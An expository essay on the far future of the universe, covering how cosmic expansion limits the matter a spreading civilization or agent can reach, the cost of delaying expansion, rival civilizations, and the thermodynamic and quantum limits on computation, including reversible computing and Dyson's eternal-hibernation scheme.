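Gravity holds some groups of galaxies together while the space between groups expands. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* puts the threshold for staying bound at a present density of 18.6 times the cosmic average. Sandberg and colleagues quote an equivalent rule that an object with a radius of a million parsecs (3.3 million light years) needs a mass of at least 3 × 10^12 Suns, and that the required mass grows with the cube of the radius.

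The supercluster in the paper's table has a mass of 3.3 × 10^47 kilograms, which is that of a ball 330 million light years in radius at the average density of the universe. It would need about 18 times as much mass to hold together, so most of it would drift apart. A cluster, such as the Virgo cluster with its thousand or so galaxies, would stay together.

Our galaxy belongs to the Local Group, which has about 55 members, most of them small. Nagamine and Loeb's simulation in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* found that the expansion of the universe will carry the Local Group away from Virgo. The merged Milky Way and Andromeda will eventually be the only massive galaxy within our horizon. Estimates of when ships and signals can no longer pass between neighbouring groups range from about 100 billion years, the figure Hooper (2018) uses in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, to 175 billion,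 and Ord calculates about 150 billion. Ships limited to 2 per cent of light speed would be confined to the Local Group after about 80 billion years.

How much an agent loses when its outposts can no longer communicate depends on its goal. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilization that values contact among its parts gains little by spreading beyond the largest gravitationally bound cluster. An agent that only maximizes the number of paperclips loses nothing, because paperclips in isolated galaxies still add to the total.

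### Hauling matter home

An agent that wants its resources in one place could try to bring them together before the links break. Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much would survive the trip. The best possible rocket turns its own mass into light and fires it backwards. By the time it reaches a fraction β of light speed, the share of its mass that remains is

√((1 − β)/(1 + β)).

Matter receding at half the speed of light must be accelerated to at least that speed towards home, so at most 58 per cent of it gets back. By one calculation, 35 per cent of the mass arrives from the whole region out to about 14.5 billion light years, where space recedes at light speed.

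That calculation leaves out the outward trip, during which the cargo moves farther away even if the crew travels at light speed. When that trip is included, nothing from beyond about 8.2 billion light years can be brought back, and the retrievable share falls to 7.7 per cent of the same total. Ord gets the same distance more simply, since a round trip can extend to only half the radius of the reachable universe.

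Even so, 7.7 per cent is about 2,700 times the mass of a dense supercluster. But the calculation assumes that dark matter and thin gas can be used as fuel. If neither can, the yield falls by a factor of about a hundred, and pulling matter out of its own cluster's gravity takes still more energy. The calculation also leaves out the acceleration of the expansion and the need to slow down at the end.

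Hooper proposes that an agent could enclose a star, collect its light and use that energy to push the star towards home. Reflecting the light in one direction would accelerate a star like the Sun to only 0.007 per cent of light speed after a billion years. Expelling part of the star's mass as propellant could in principle give 1.2 per cent, though Hooper doesn't specify how this would be done. Heavy stars burn out on the way and the faintest never gain enough speed, so the best candidates have between 0.2 and 1 solar mass. With a maximum speed of a tenth of light speed and perfect efficiency, an agent could gather such stars from up to about 160 million light years away. Thirty billion years from now, the Local Group would then have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise.

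Hauling matter back makes sense only for an agent that needs it in one place, because the rockets would consume more than half of even the matter close enough to return. An agent that values resources linearly and doesn't care where they are would do better to use each galaxy's matter on the spot.

### What a year of delay costs

The radius of the reachable universe, 16.5 billion light years, shrinks by one light year per year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so it shrinks by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year, or roughly one in 5 billion. Ord gives approximate losses for longer delays: 0.02 per cent after a million years, 0.2 per cent after ten million, 2 per cent after a hundred million, 20 per cent after a billion and 80 per cent after ten billion.

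Suppose that an agent values what it reaches in proportion to its size and does not mind when it gets it. Its chance of success is p if it starts now and p′ if it waits t years, and waiting loses a share s of what it could have reached. Waiting pays if

p′(1 − s) > p, or p′/p > 1/(1 − s).

For small losses, the right-hand side is very nearly 1 + s, so waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the share lost.

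An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success today would lose 0.2 per cent of the reachable universe if it spent ten million years testing its probes, so the testing is worthwhile if it raises the chance above 50.1 per cent. If it raises the chance to 51 per cent, the agent can expect to end up with 1.8 per cent more than if it had launched at once. The required proportional rise in the chance is roughly equal to the share lost for short delays, but not for a delay of a billion years, when the agent would lose a fifth and its chance would have to rise by a quarter, from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

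Better ships can justify waiting in the same way. Launching at 80 instead of 50 per cent of light speed multiplies the reachable mass by 6.6, so spending a billion years to develop the faster probe would be well worth it if that were the only way to get one. The absolute loss is enormous, at three galaxies for each year of delay, and Bostrom's argument about delay relies on losses of this kind. But an agent weighing a delay against a better chance of success needs to consider only the fraction of reachable mass it would lose.

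### Other expanding civilizations

These totals assume that nobody else is collecting matter and energy. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) models expanding civilizations as bubbles that appear in scattered places and grow until they fill space. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler model of this kind, with three parameters that can be estimated from data.

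If evolution must get through n very unlikely steps to produce advanced life, the chance that it has done so by time t grows as t^n, and the history of life on Earth suggests that n is around 6. Hanson and colleagues estimate how often expanding civilizations appear by treating humanity's date as typical of when they start. Slow expanders would fill large, visible patches of our sky, and we see none, which suggests that these civilizations expand fast. Fast expanders mostly arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them coming.

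In the fitted model, such civilizations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, which is about twice Ord's, the reachable universe holds about 38 billion galaxies. Rivals would therefore reduce an agent's share by a factor of about 1,000 to 400,000. In the units of the mass table, that leaves roughly 10^47 to 3 × 10^49 kilograms, at most about 5 per cent of what probes launched at half the speed of light could reach in a universe without rivals.

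The main evidence for the model is that humans seem to have appeared very early. Most stars will last far longer than the Sun, so if life can arise around them, most of it should come later, unless other civilizations fill the universe first and prevent it. Our early appearance would be much less surprising if planets of small stars were uninhabitable, for instance because of flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if life is confined to Earth-like paths. Their estimates also depend heavily on a single data point, the date humans appeared.

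The speed estimate depends on expansion being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the absence of conspicuous galaxy-wide civilizations does not rule out a quiet expansion by machines. Ord describes how a civilization could hide by delaying conspicuous work in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer warn anyone in its path. Quiet expansion could also be slower, and in the model the number of galaxies each civilization holds is proportional to the cube of the expansion speed.

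An agent also loses more by delaying if it has rivals. Suppose neighbours are already expanding on every side and would meet the agent's frontier in a billion years if it left now. If it leaves ten million years late and travels at the same speed as they do, the frontiers meet closer to its home by half the distance it would have covered in those ten million years. The agent loses about 1.5 per cent of its volume, compared with 0.2 per cent without rivals, and the break-even chance in the earlier example rises from 50.1 to about 50.8 per cent.

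If dark energy faded until its equation-of-state parameter w stayed above −1/3, expansion would stop accelerating and light could eventually reach any galaxy, however distant. Other civilizations would then be the main limit on how much territory an agent could claim. Ord argues that in an infinite universe, however rare civilizations are, an expanding one would eventually meet others on all sides and end up with a finite share.

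## The least a computation can cost

An agent that has collected matter and energy must turn them into something it wants. Computing is the activity whose minimum energy use physicists understand best. An ordinary computer constantly overwrites intermediate results, and overwriting each bit uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, the Landauer limit. A better design avoids most of this energy use, but some always remains.

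### Erasures per kilogram

Suppose an agent converts a kilogram of matter entirely into energy, which gives 9 × 10^16 joules, and uses it all to erase bits. It can erase at most 9 × 10^16 / (kT ln 2) bits.

| Temperature of the surroundings | Erasures per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 300 K (a warm room) | 3 × 10^37 |
| 2.7 K (the microwave background today) | 3 × 10^39 |
| 10^-8 K | 9 × 10^47 |
| 2.7 × 10^-30 K (the de Sitter temperature) | 3 × 10^69 |

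Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, did the same calculation for a planetary system. At today's background temperature, the Sun's mass would supply enough energy for about 7 × 10^69 erasures. At the de Sitter temperature, two kilograms would be enough for the same number.

The table assumes that the agent extracts all the energy from the matter. Stars and black holes release far less, which lowers the counts in proportion. The table also assumes that all the entropy goes into a bath at the stated temperature. An agent that can still use a reservoir doesn't need to spend that much energy, so the last row doesn't show that the agent would gain by waiting.

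The machine must also be as cold as its surroundings, which is difficult because it gives off heat. Once its own heat dominates, its temperature is proportional to the fourth root of the power it uses. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a machine the size of a supercluster, 160 million light years in radius, would sit at about 3 × 10^-11 kelvin if it used a single watt. Using the same energy 10,000 times faster would make it ten times hotter and cut the number of erasures to a tenth. At 10^-30 kelvin, the machine would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from one erasure. Sandberg and colleagues think 10^-8 kelvin is more realistic. Below that, most errors come from quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through barriers they lack the energy to climb, and further cooling does little to prevent these errors.

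### Limits on speed and storage

Each step of a computation normally takes the machine from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly this can happen. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each with a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinguishable from its earlier self only when the hands have turned far enough to cancel out. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least

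h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant and E is the average energy above the lowest possible level. An equal combination of the levels 0 and 2E reaches the limit, because after a time h/4E one hand has made half a turn and the other has not moved.

A system changes state fastest when it switches back and forth between two states. Moving through a long sequence of new states takes at least h/2E per step, so each joule allows at most about 3 × 10^33 steps per second. Dividing the energy among many processors does not change the total rate, since each one runs proportionally slower.

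In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the two-state rate to one kilogram in a volume of one litre and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The machine's maximum possible entropy limits its memory. Lloyd estimated that the kilogram could store 2 × 10^31 bits, but only if all of it became radiation at about 600 million kelvin. Even if just one operation in 10^10 went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

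Ordinary matter is a more sensible standard. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, and Lloyd estimates that it could perform around 10^40 operations per second if each nucleus stored one bit. Sandberg and colleagues estimate a practical limit of about 10^69 bits for a whole supercluster, or roughly one light atom per bit.

Real machines may not reach the quantum speed limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a state which gives some probability to every possible condition can never reach it, and any warm body is in such a state. A machine might also get around the limit. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) designed a quantum system that spreads over many stages of a calculation at once. It passes through only about three distinguishable states however many steps the calculation has, so its speed relative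 to its energy has no upper bound. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit also requires limits on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast it can send signals.

Speed would rarely be the binding limit in the far future. At 10^40 operations per second, one kilogram of computer could perform all the erasures that the energy in a second kilogram could power today in a third of a second. At the de Sitter temperature, the second kilogram would power far more erasures, and performing them would take about 10^22 years. That is still less than a trillionth of the shortest proton lifetime consistent with the Super-Kamiokande result. A very cold machine need not be slow because, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, the energy in its hardware's mass also counts toward its speed. An energy of kT at the de Sitter temperature allows only one step every 140 billion years or so, but the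 mass of a single electron allows one every 2 × 10^-21 seconds.

Signal delay is a more serious constraint. A message takes 326 million years to cross the supercluster-sized machine. This would hardly affect an agent whose work splits into independent local pieces, but an agent that needed to update a single overall state before each step would run extremely slowly.

### Computing without erasing

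Charles Bennett, who co-wrote the comment on aestivation, showed in 1973 that a computer need not erase its intermediate results. Ordinary logic destroys information. For example, AND gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping its inputs. It takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the others, and applying the gate again restores the 0.

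Suppose a machine must compute whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. It uses two scratch bits, s and r, and one bit for the answer. The table shows the case where a, b and c are all 1.

| Step | a, b, c | s | r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put a AND b into s | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Put s AND c into r | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy r to the answer | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
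| Repeat the gate on r | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat the gate on s | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine computes, copies the result onto blank bits, and then runs the computation backwards, which makes its scratch bits blank again without erasing them. The copying is also reversible, since subtracting the original from the copy undoes it. The same steps work for any input, even an unknown one.

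Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, explains why ordinary computers waste energy when they erase scratch bits. Erasing a random bit moves its entropy to the surroundings, so the total need not rise. But a scratch bit is not random, because the inputs determine it. Erasing it still adds entropy to the surroundings while the data loses none, so the total rises.

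### Trading memory for time

Running the whole computation backwards doubles the number of steps, and the machine must store every intermediate result until the reversal begins. A trillion-step calculation would need memory for a trillion results. In 1989 Bennett showed how to do this with far less memory.

Bennett compares the method to crossing a river on stepping stones that the traveller lays and lifts along the way. Each stone is a saved copy of the machine's working state. The machine can lay or lift a stone only when the one before it is in place, because it needs the earlier state to compute or uncompute the next. To cross four steps, the machine can lay stones 1 to 4 and then lift 3, 2 and 1, which takes seven moves and four stones. It can also do it with three stones in nine moves:

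1. Lay 1, lay 2, lift 1.
2. Lay 3, lay 4, lift 3.
3. Lay 1 again, lift 2, lift 1.

Repeating this pattern at larger scales covers 2^m steps in 3^m moves with m + 1 stones. Covering about a trillion steps this way needs only 41 stones but takes 11 million moves per step. Dividing the journey into more segments gives a better balance between moves and stones. With 10,000 segments at each of three levels, the machine covers a trillion steps in about eight trillion moves with fewer than 30,000 stones.

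For very long calculations, the machine's running time can grow as the original number of steps raised to the power 1 + ε, for any ε above 0. But the memory needed then has a factor of ε × 2^(1/ε), according to *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games*, which includes a correction made in 1990. This factor is about 100 when ε is 0.1 and over 50,000 when ε is 0.05.

Extra moves also use energy, because any machine running at a finite speed loses some to friction. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, worked out which combination of reversible moves and erasures uses the least energy on a machine with limited memory. For a long calculation, the best plan repeats a reversible block of steps and then erases one saved state. Suppose that the machine can hold four saved states at once and that one erasure uses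 as much energy as eight reversible moves. The best block is then four steps long and takes nine moves and one erasure. This uses as much energy as 17 moves, or 4.25 per step, compared with 9 per step if the machine erases every old state as soon as possible.

If erasing takes less energy than a reversible move, the machine should erase everything, and more memory doesn't help. Erasing takes less energy relative to a reversible move when the machine runs fast or its surroundings are very cold, since the Landauer limit falls with temperature and friction may not. A machine in a cold universe therefore benefits from reversible computing only if it also runs slowly enough. When it runs extremely slowly, friction becomes negligible, and each extra memory slot halves the energy still spent on erasure.

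### Friction, errors, new memory and new information

*The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett 1982) compares two kinds of reversible machine. In one, invented by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, hard balls collide with each other and fixed mirrors, and the pattern of balls that comes out is the answer. In theory it runs at full speed without losing energy. But each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path, so an error of one part in 10^15 would ruin the calculation after a few dozen collisions. Even if the balls started on perfect paths, the changing gravity of turbulent gas in nearby stars would scramble them within a few hundred collisions.

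The other kind uses random motion instead of resisting it. One example is the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Heat makes it jiggle forwards and backwards along the strand, and a small chemical push makes forward steps slightly more likely. If the push supplies a small energy d per step, the net speed is proportional to d, so the enzyme loses half as much energy per step when it moves half as fast. Driven machines that change slowly and smoothly follow the same rule, so the energy they lose to friction per step is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the time a step takes.

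A slower machine makes more errors, however, because its bits have more time to flip. The chance that heat pushes a bit over a barrier of height B is proportional to e^(−B/kT). Bennett gives 100 kT as the typical strength of a chemical bond. If heat pushes a bit against a barrier of that height 10^13 times a second, about the rate at which molecules vibrate, the bit flips about once in 10^23 years. A memory of 10^25 such bits would still have an error about every three days.

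Sandberg and colleagues note that making each new blank bit also takes at least the Landauer limit in energy, in addition to the work of building the hardware. Blanking one bit per nucleus in a kilogram of matter takes only about 260 joules at the present background temperature, and a machine that cleans up its scratch bits has to do this only once.

The longer an agent observes its surroundings, the more energy it needs to erase what it has recorded. Bennett explains this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to create free energy from nothing. Measuring a molecule takes no minimum amount of energy, but the demon must eventually erase old records to make room for new ones, and erasure does take a minimum amount. Similarly, an agent must use energy for every unpredictable bit that it observes and later discards. A sensor producing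 a billion such bits a second for 10^14 years would require 3 × 10^30 erasures, about a billionth of the number that the energy in one kilogram of matter could power today. Friction and errors are the larger concern because they occur at every step.

### The best speed

Friction falls as a step gets slower and errors rise, so there is a speed that wastes the least. Bennett and colleagues point this out in an appendix to their comment on aestivation, and the optimum follows from a short calculation. Let friction produce a/τ bits of entropy per step and errors produce bτ, where a and b depend on the machine. The total is

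a/τ + bτ = (√(a/τ) − √(bτ))² + 2√(ab).

The squared term cannot be negative, so the total is never less than 2√(ab). It reaches that floor when the squared term is zero, which happens when

τ = √(a/b).

At this speed friction and errors cost the same amount.

Suppose that friction uses one bit of negentropy per step when a step takes a nanosecond (a = 10^-9), and that errors add a thousandth of a bit for each second a step lasts (b = 10^-3). The most efficient step then takes a millisecond and uses two millionths of a bit. A machine running a thousand times faster or slower would use about 500 times as much negentropy per step. At the most efficient speed, a kilogram's worth of erasures at 2.7 kelvin would be enough for about 10^45 steps, compared with 3 × 10^39 at one bit per step.

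Making errors 100 times rarer would cut the floor to a tenth and make the best step ten times longer. The number b covers errors in the whole memory, including idle bits, so storing many intermediate results uses extra negentropy. Thumann and Soloveichik leave this out, so in their model the slowest clock is always best if there is no deadline. The optimum here applies when negentropy is the scarce resource. An agent with too little hardware, or too little time before its hardware decays, would run faster and waste more negentropy.

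### Why noisy machines need blank bits

A reversible machine needs blank bits to correct its own errors. One simple way to protect a bit is to store it three times and go with the majority. Correcting 100, 010 or 001 gives 000 in each case, so the result contains no record of which copy was wrong. A reversible machine can't discard that information, so it has to write it to blank bits.

In *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues proved a limit on how long a reversible machine can keep information without a supply of blank bits. They assumed that each bit, including those only in storage, flips with probability p at every time step. Each round of noise then multiplies the information in the machine by at most (1 − 2p)², and reversible steps cannot restore what is lost. If p is 1 per cent, at most about 96 per cent of the information survives each round,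 and a machine that starts with a million bits has less than one left after about 340 steps. If p is one in a million, this takes a few million steps. Better hardware delays the loss in proportion but does not prevent it.

Aharonov and colleagues describe a machine that starts with all the spare copies it will need. For a calculation of d steps, it begins with 3^d copies of every bit and keeps a third of them after each step, so 100 steps would need 5 × 10^47 copies. They prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable if all the bits must be present at the beginning. If the machine can bring in fresh blank bits as it goes, it can do anything an ordinary computer can. It can also do so without fresh bits if only its gates make errors and its stored bits are safe, so the exponential growth depends on memory decaying.

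Machines with a very regular design still have this problem. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) proves a similar result for grids of cells that all update by the same reversible rule.

The blank bits fill up with records of errors, and the machine must erase them before reusing them. When errors are rare, most of the record gives their locations. If one bit in a million flips between checks, even a perfectly compressed record needs about 21 bits per flip. The b in the best-speed formula must include these bits.

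Aharonov and colleagues extend their theorem to quantum computers, so quantum error correction also needs a constant supply of fresh bits. In the surface code, a widely studied scheme, a 25 by 25 grid of quantum bits can protect a single one. Checking for errors takes another 624 quantum bits, which the machine measures and resets in each round. At a million rounds a second, this is about 600 million resets per second for one protected bit. Most of the measurements would show nothing unusual, so a machine that compressed the results reversibly could erase far fewer bits.

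Quantum computers may use less energy than ordinary ones on some problems. *Energy-Consumption Advantage of Quantum Computation* (2023) derives an upper bound on the energy a quantum computer needs, including error correction. It compares this with a lower bound for ordinary computers, based on the energy needed to erase the information they must look up. The comparison assumes that the energy per quantum operation doesn't grow too fast as the machine gets larger.

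### How close hardware has come

| Process | Energy, in multiples of the Landauer limit at its own temperature |
|---|---|
| A nerve cell firing once | 10^11 |
| Switching in a conventional chip | 10^6 |
| A superconducting logic element, measured in 2013 | 250 |
| A junction in a superconducting adder, 2019 | 35 |
| Adding one unit to a DNA, RNA or protein chain | 30 to 140 |

The figures for cells come from Bennett's 1982 review. The figure for conventional chips comes from *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing reversible circuits. Slow experiments on single bits, each stored as the position of a tiny particle in liquid, have come close to the Landauer limit. Thumann and Soloveichik report that the extra energy used in these experiments falls as 1/τ, as the friction formula predicts.

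A conventional chip stores a bit as charge on a wire and throws away the energy each time the bit changes. In adiabatic circuits, the power supply raises and lowers the voltage gradually and takes most of the energy back. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips with ordinary transistors. The start-up Vaire Computing, which hopes to sell such chips, announced its first test chip in 2025. As much power flows into an adiabatic chip as into a conventional one, and the saving depends on the supply recovering and reusing the energy that flows back. In *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*, Loss (2026) notes that these circuits still move thousands of kT per logic element at room temperature, though they recover part of it.

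Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the limit. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2013 measurement by Nobuyuki Yoshikawa's group that found a loss of 10^-20 joules, and a 2019 adder from the same group that lost 24 kT per junction. These circuits run at about 4 kelvin, so the adder's junctions lose less energy than the Landauer limit at room temperature. But on Earth a refrigerator has to pump the heat out, and even an ideal one would raise the total to 35 times the room-temperature limit. An agent in a colder universe would not have to spend that extra energy on refrigeration.

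Loss proposes using the spins of single electrons, which could store, move and process bits in the same device. With the energy losses assumed for an existing device, a gate would use about 100 times the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin, and a better design might use less than that limit. Nobody has yet built a reversible computer this way.

Reversible logic can save energy long before hardware gets near the Landauer limit. According to *RENESIS*, when an adiabatic circuit erases a bit, it loses the whole switching energy, about a million times the limit, so every erasure avoided saves that much. Using half the energy means running about half as fast, so these circuits suit repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy.

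## Whether computing can go on forever

At the de Sitter temperature, a kilogram of matter would power a finite number of erasures, about 3 × 10^69. If the surroundings could go on cooling, each erasure would take less energy than the one before, and a finite store of energy might support endless computing. In 1979, Dyson described how a society could do this. Krauss and Starkman later argued that none could, in any universe. The dispute mostly depends on whether the surroundings have a lowest temperature, and on whether a machine with a fixed amount of matter can keep getting bigger.

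### Dyson's schedule

Dyson assumed that thought depends on a body's structure and not on its material. If thought needed flesh and blood, life would need warmth and a steady supply of free energy, and it would end when the supply did. If only structure matters, engineers could in principle build colder copies of a thinking body. If every energy in a copy's body were half that of the original, and the copy lived at half the temperature, it would do everything at half speed and notice no difference, because a quantum system changes at a rate proportional to its energies. Dyson called this the biological scaling hypothesis and admitted that nobody could test it. The hypothesis applies to bodies that are each built for their own temperature, whereas a lizard that gets cold keeps the same body and slows down far more sharply.

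On this hypothesis, the number of thoughts per second is proportional to the temperature T. Each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy Q, and disposing of it takes energy proportional to T, so the power is proportional to QT². Halving the temperature halves the speed of thought and quarters the power, so each thought uses half as much energy. Dyson estimated Q for a person, who gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, by assuming one moment of consciousness per second. The result is about 10^23 bits per moment, or 10^33 for all of humanity.

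A creature could not compute forever just by cooling, because it would eventually be unable to get rid of its waste heat. Dyson proved that a radiator with N electrons at temperature T can give off heat at a rate at most proportional to NT³, which falls faster than the creature's power use as it cools. A creature of complexity Q would overheat below about (Q/N) × 10^-12 kelvin. For a society as complex as ours, with as many electrons as Earth's biosphere, the limit is about 10^-21 kelvin.

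Dyson's way out was hibernation. The society is awake for only a fraction g of the time, and its radiator keeps giving off heat while it sleeps. If g falls in step with T, the radiator can always keep up. Let both fall as t^(−p), where t is the age of the universe:

- Thoughts per year are proportional to gT, or t^(−2p). Their total grows without limit if p is at most 1/2.
- Power is proportional to gT², or t^(−3p). The total energy is finite if p is greater than 1/3.

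Any p in that range allows endless thought on a finite supply of energy. Dyson chose 3/8, and the table uses that value for 10 billion people who start today at 300 kelvin and use 200 watts each.

| Age of the universe (years) | Temperature (K) | Fraction of time awake | Waking life so far (years) | Energy used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^14 | 9.5 | 3% | 5 × 10^11 | 68% |
| 1.4 × 10^18 | 0.3 | 10^-3 | 5 × 10^12 | 90% |
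| 1.4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^-4 | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^14 | 99% |
| 1.4 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^-7 | 10^-9 | 5 × 10^16 | 99.9% |

The power falls as t^(−9/8), so the whole future uses only eight times as much energy as the society would use at today's rate over the present age of the universe. This is about 7 × 10^30 joules, or what the Sun gives off in about five hours. But the society has to live more and more slowly. In the last row, a single moment of thought takes 32 years and is followed by at least 32 billion years of sleep.

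### A floor under the temperature

An agent cannot avoid such a schedule by collecting energy forever. Krauss and Starkman calculated that the total energy it could collect is finite, even if dark energy fades. Each time distances double, the density of matter falls eightfold and that of radiation sixteenfold, and gravity can pull in only a limited amount of matter from the expanding surroundings. A black hole could sweep up radiation endlessly only if it began with more mass than the visible universe contains.

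Dyson's scheme needs surroundings that keep getting colder. If dark energy is constant, the temperature stops falling at about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. Each thought then uses a fixed minimum of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts, whatever the value of p. The society in the table would reach this temperature after about 4 × 10^95 years, having had about 10^32 years of waking life. Its remaining energy would support about twice that many additional years of waking life.

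Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated how much computing this leaves. They imagined an agent that sends out machines in every direction at nearly the speed of light, to turn matter into light and beam it home. If space expands exponentially, the light gets back only from within half the distance to the horizon, which contains an eighth of the volume. By their estimate, the expansion leaves only an eighth of that energy by the time it arrives. The agent therefore receives 1/64 of the energy of all the matter within the horizon, or 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Erasing one bit at the de Sitter temperature takes

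kT ln 2 ≈ 2.6 × 10^-53 joules,

and dividing one by the other gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, a civilization would reach the limit in about 600 years.

The figure applies to bits that an agent processes in one place. Krauss and Starkman found that if the machines computed where they were and sent back only results, they would process about a sixth as many bits, because each has limited time before it loses contact. An agent that doesn't need the results in one place could use the 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms within reach of the fastest probes to power about 7 × 10^121 erasures, some fifty times the limit, in galaxies that never exchange signals. Reversible machines could take many more steps per erasure, but errors would still use up some negentropy at every step, so the total would remain finite.

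If w is below −1, the horizon gets warmer over time, so it is best to compute early. Krauss and Starkman found that computing where the energy is would then beat bringing the energy home, by a factor of up to 10^10 for w = −1.2.

### Surroundings that keep cooling

Freese and Kinney (2002) pointed out in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that the temperature floor exists only if dark energy's density never changes. If w is constant and above −1, the expansion rate falls as 1/t, and the horizon's temperature falls with it. Dyson's society cools no faster than t^(−1/2), so its surroundings stay colder than it is. This is true however close w is to −1, so Dyson's schedule is possible at w = −0.9999 but not at exactly −1.

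Freese and Kinney also considered quintessence, a form of dark energy that comes from a slowly rolling field φ. Suppose that its energy is proportional to φ^n with n negative, so that the energy drops as the field grows. The horizon's temperature then falls as

t^(−|n|/(4 + |n|)).

To use only a finite amount of energy, Dyson's society must cool faster than t^(−1/3), and its surroundings must cool faster still. The surroundings cool as t^(−|n|/(4 + |n|)), which is faster than t^(−1/3) only if n is below −2. With n = −4 they cool as t^(−1/2), which is fast enough. With n = −1 they cool only as t^(−1/5), so the society would eventually have to be colder than its surroundings.

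The evidence for a changing w is still near 3σ, so nobody knows which of these universes is ours. Freese and Kinney also found that quantum computers could get far more thought out of a given supply but could not make a finite amount of thought infinite.

### Waking up on time

A sleeping society needs a clock to wake it. Krauss and Starkman object that any such clock is a machine with some minimum complexity, so it uses power, produces heat and faces the same radiation limit as the society. It also has a finite number of parts and will eventually break.

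Krauss and Starkman, in *Fate of Life*, describe a clock that uses no power while it waits. Two balls drift slowly towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. Longer sleeps need slower balls, and the balls will eventually miss because quantum mechanics prevents a ball's position and speed from both being exact. The uncertainty in a ball's position grows to at least about √(ħτ/m) after a time τ, where m is its mass. For one-kilogram balls, it reaches 10 centimetres after about 3 × 10^24 years. On Dyson's schedule, sleeps become that long only when the universe is about 10^53 years old. Wider balls of the same mass would work for longer, but they would have to keep getting wider as the sleeps lengthened.

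Breakdowns are harder to prevent. As temperatures fall, breakdowns caused by heat become rare so quickly that a clock might never have one, but quantum tunnelling continues even at absolute zero. Dyson estimated that tunnelling rearranges the atoms in any rock within about 10^65 years, so over such times rock flows like a liquid. A clock made of solid parts would lose its shape unless someone rebuilt it.

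A society of ten billion people could take turns keeping watch, with someone always awake, until the waking fraction drops below one in ten billion after about 6 × 10^36 years. From then on, the clocks must work unattended for longer and longer stretches. Krauss and Starkman argue that no one has proposed a specific mechanism that would do this forever on finite energy. That is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that no such mechanism could exist. Looking back on the argument in *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe*, published in Creative Nonfiction, Krauss writes that "No one really knows" whether hibernation this deep is possible.

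### Losing touch with the surroundings

In a universe without a temperature floor, the background radiation thins out so much that each particle in a machine absorbs only a finite number of photons over all time. Krauss and Starkman infer that the machine eventually loses thermal contact with its surroundings. Losing contact is a serious problem for a slow reversible computer, which relies on staying in equilibrium with a heat bath. It matters less for Dyson's society, which only has to give off heat.

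However, giving off heat also becomes difficult. A warm body radiates mostly at wavelengths inversely proportional to its temperature, and it radiates poorly when they are much longer than the body. The typical wavelength is about a hundredth of a millimetre at 300 kelvin and about 10 kilometres at 3 × 10^-7 kelvin, the temperature in the table's last row. Dyson's formula for the radiator assumes this problem never arises, so the society would have to enlarge its radiator as t^(3/8) to keep the formula valid. Space expands faster than that in all the universes where the schedule is possible, so there would be room.

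### Running out of lower energy states

Krauss and Starkman's most general objection comes from quantum mechanics. When a machine gives off heat, it and its fuel end up with less energy than before. A machine that does this endlessly needs an endless series of energy levels, each lower than the last. But a finite body in a fixed volume has a lowest level, with a gap between it and the next level up. Once the temperature is far below that gap, the body can never again absorb or emit heat.

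The energy gap is smaller in larger systems. For an electron free to move in a box one metre across, the gap corresponds to a temperature of about 10^-14 kelvin, which Dyson's society would reach after about 10^54 years. In a box ten times as wide, the gap is a hundred times smaller. A machine could avoid freezing by growing, as long as its width increases at least as fast as 1/√T.

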